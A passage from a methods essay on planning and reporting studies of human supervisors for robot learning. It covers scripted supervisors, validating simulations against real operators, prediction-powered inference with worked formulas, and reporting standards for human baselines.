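Few robotics laboratories can afford 76 operators, so researchers should start with scripted supervisors and recruit people only for the questions that scripts can't answer. They would first give a scripted supervisor one fault at a time, such as taking over too early, taking over too late, steering towards hazards or losing attention over a session. Each fault should have a random version and a consistent one. The researchers would then train A and B with every script and note where the ranking changes. If A loses badly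 under a plausible fault, they can fix A or drop the claim before recruiting anyone.

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) discuss this approach for experiments that use language models as participants. They call it "simulate-then-validate" and consider it suitable for exploration, but explain why the simulated results aren't evidence about people. In a comparison with 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Hullman and colleagues add that a simulated ranking is less precise than it looks, so a narrow win in simulation may mean nothing.

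The next round tests the scripts against people whose data were not used to build them. The researchers should record the predicted winner and the size of its lead before anyone starts. It also helps to choose methods that the scripts rank differently, such as HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger. Having a few people supervise those two methods could show which script to trust, and would be a harder test of the scripts than the one in which the progress gate matched human rankings.

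The real people used to check a simulator must include weak supervisors. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts 80% success with experts, but predicts 70% with novices when the truth is 60%. Its average error across the two groups is only 5 points, but it misses half of the drop in success between experts and novices. Hullman and colleagues cite a similar result for simulated labels. Labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time, because errors can be related to what is being studied.

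The final round is a preregistered human study of the most important comparison, using the faults that caused trouble for the scripts. If the researchers still can't afford enough participants, they can make a narrower claim, such as non-inferiority for A alone. They can also make their data easy for others to build on, as Campos and Adorno did by using Bayesian methods, partly so that later studies could start from their estimates. Several laboratories with ten operators each could combine their results to answer questions that none could answer alone, if they all use the same quality test.

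### Correcting simulations with a few people

Prediction-powered inference is a way to combine a few human results with many simulated ones. A laboratory could give its short quality test to 440 people and build a simulated supervisor to match each person's scores. It would then run the full experiment with all 440 simulated supervisors, but with only 40 of the people, chosen at random. Let Y be the success rate with a real person and f the rate with that person's simulated counterpart. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimate of the human average as

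estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

The left-hand sum covers the N = 400 simulated supervisors with no human result, and the right-hand sum covers the n = 40 pairs. If the 400 average 80%, and the 40 people average 70% while their counterparts average 78%, the estimate is 80 − 8 = 72%. The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, however bad the simulator is. A bad simulator makes the estimate less precise, as the variance shows:

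variance = Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

Suppose Y and f both have a standard deviation of 15 points. If their correlation is 0.7, the 40 people and the simulator together give an estimate as precise as 57 people would without simulation. If the correlation is 0.3, the estimate is only as precise as one from 27 people, so the laboratory would have done better to ignore the simulator.

*PPI++* (2023) reduces this risk by multiplying the simulated results by a weight that shrinks towards zero as the correlation does. With the best possible weight, the 40 people would give as precise an estimate as 72 people at a correlation of 0.7, or 44 at 0.3. When simulations are plentiful, the proportion by which the number of people can be reduced is roughly the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 about halves the number needed. *PPI++* describes its method as "essentially never worse" than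 using the human data alone.

That isn't true of small studies, because the researchers have to estimate the weight from the same few people. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that, for normally distributed results and unlimited simulations, the method helps only when the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). A safer version, cross-fitting, estimates the weight from each half of the people and applies it to the other half. It needs a correlation above 1/√(n/2 − 2).

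| People | Correlation needed | With cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | never helps |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Without cross-fitting, the confidence intervals also tend to be too narrow. With only the eight or ten operators of a typical robot study, prediction-powered inference is therefore risky unless the simulator is already known to be good. Chen and colleagues find that their planning formulas are least accurate below about 25 people. The formulas also assume independent observations, such as one result per person.

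To compare methods A and B, researchers apply the same formulas to each person's score with A minus their score with B. The simulator then has to predict this difference for each person. Predicting who supervises well in general doesn't help, because general skill cancels out in the subtraction. Random variation in the human runs also limits the benefit. With the variances used above and one run per method, only a third of the variation in the measured differences comes from the people rather than chance, so even a perfect simulator could reduce the number of participants needed by no more than about a third.

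So far, the method has only modestly reduced the number of real trials needed. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used it to test finished robot policies, with simulated environments instead of simulated supervisors. They needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials when the correlation between real and simulated scores was about 0.6 to 0.7. In another test the correlation was about zero, and the method did not reduce the number of real trials.

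Language models that predict people's choices have mostly helped less. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which adding 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human decisions gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. By the formula for averages, that implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the predicted and human decisions. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a best case equivalent to nearly 50% more participants, so larger gains are possible. But simulated supervisors would have to reproduce stable differences between individuals, and Jung and Na's personas gave scores that were essentially unrelated from one session to the next.

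A laboratory that already has a simulator and can recruit 20 or more people could measure the correlation in a pilot and then decide. If it would first have to build a simulator, it would probably learn more by spending the money on extra participants.

### What to report

However well a study is planned, readers need to know what the supervisors did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. Many of these tests compare the model with human experts, so much of the standard also suits supervisor studies. For each item, it sets a minimum and further requirements for full credit.

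| STREAM asks for | A supervisor study could add |
|---|---|
| Number of people, their qualifications and how researchers recruited them | Scores on the quality test, and how many people each screening step removed |
| Time allowed, time spent, resources and incentives | Training, practice and any rules about when to intervene |
| Results with a measure of uncertainty, and the number of runs | Results for every supervisor with every method |
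| Agreement between human graders | How often a supervisor gives the same answer to the same question |
| What would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether researchers preregistered it | The margin, the minimum success rate and the main measure of quality |

When a language model grades a test, STREAM also requires the report to name the model, describe any changes to it, and state whether anyone checked its grades against people's. Researchers who simulate a supervisor could similarly publish the script or prompt, say whose data they used to build it, and report how well it matched other people.

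Current practice falls well short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for AI models that answer questions about images. Forty-nine had a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit for the people. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with STREAM's recommendations and found that the reports gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few.

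Reporting each supervisor's results is the most useful addition, because readers can then apply their own margin, look for ranking reversals and see who did worst. It also puts privacy at risk. In a laboratory with eight operators, colleagues may easily guess who was slowest, so researchers should tell participants before they consent that individual scores will be published.
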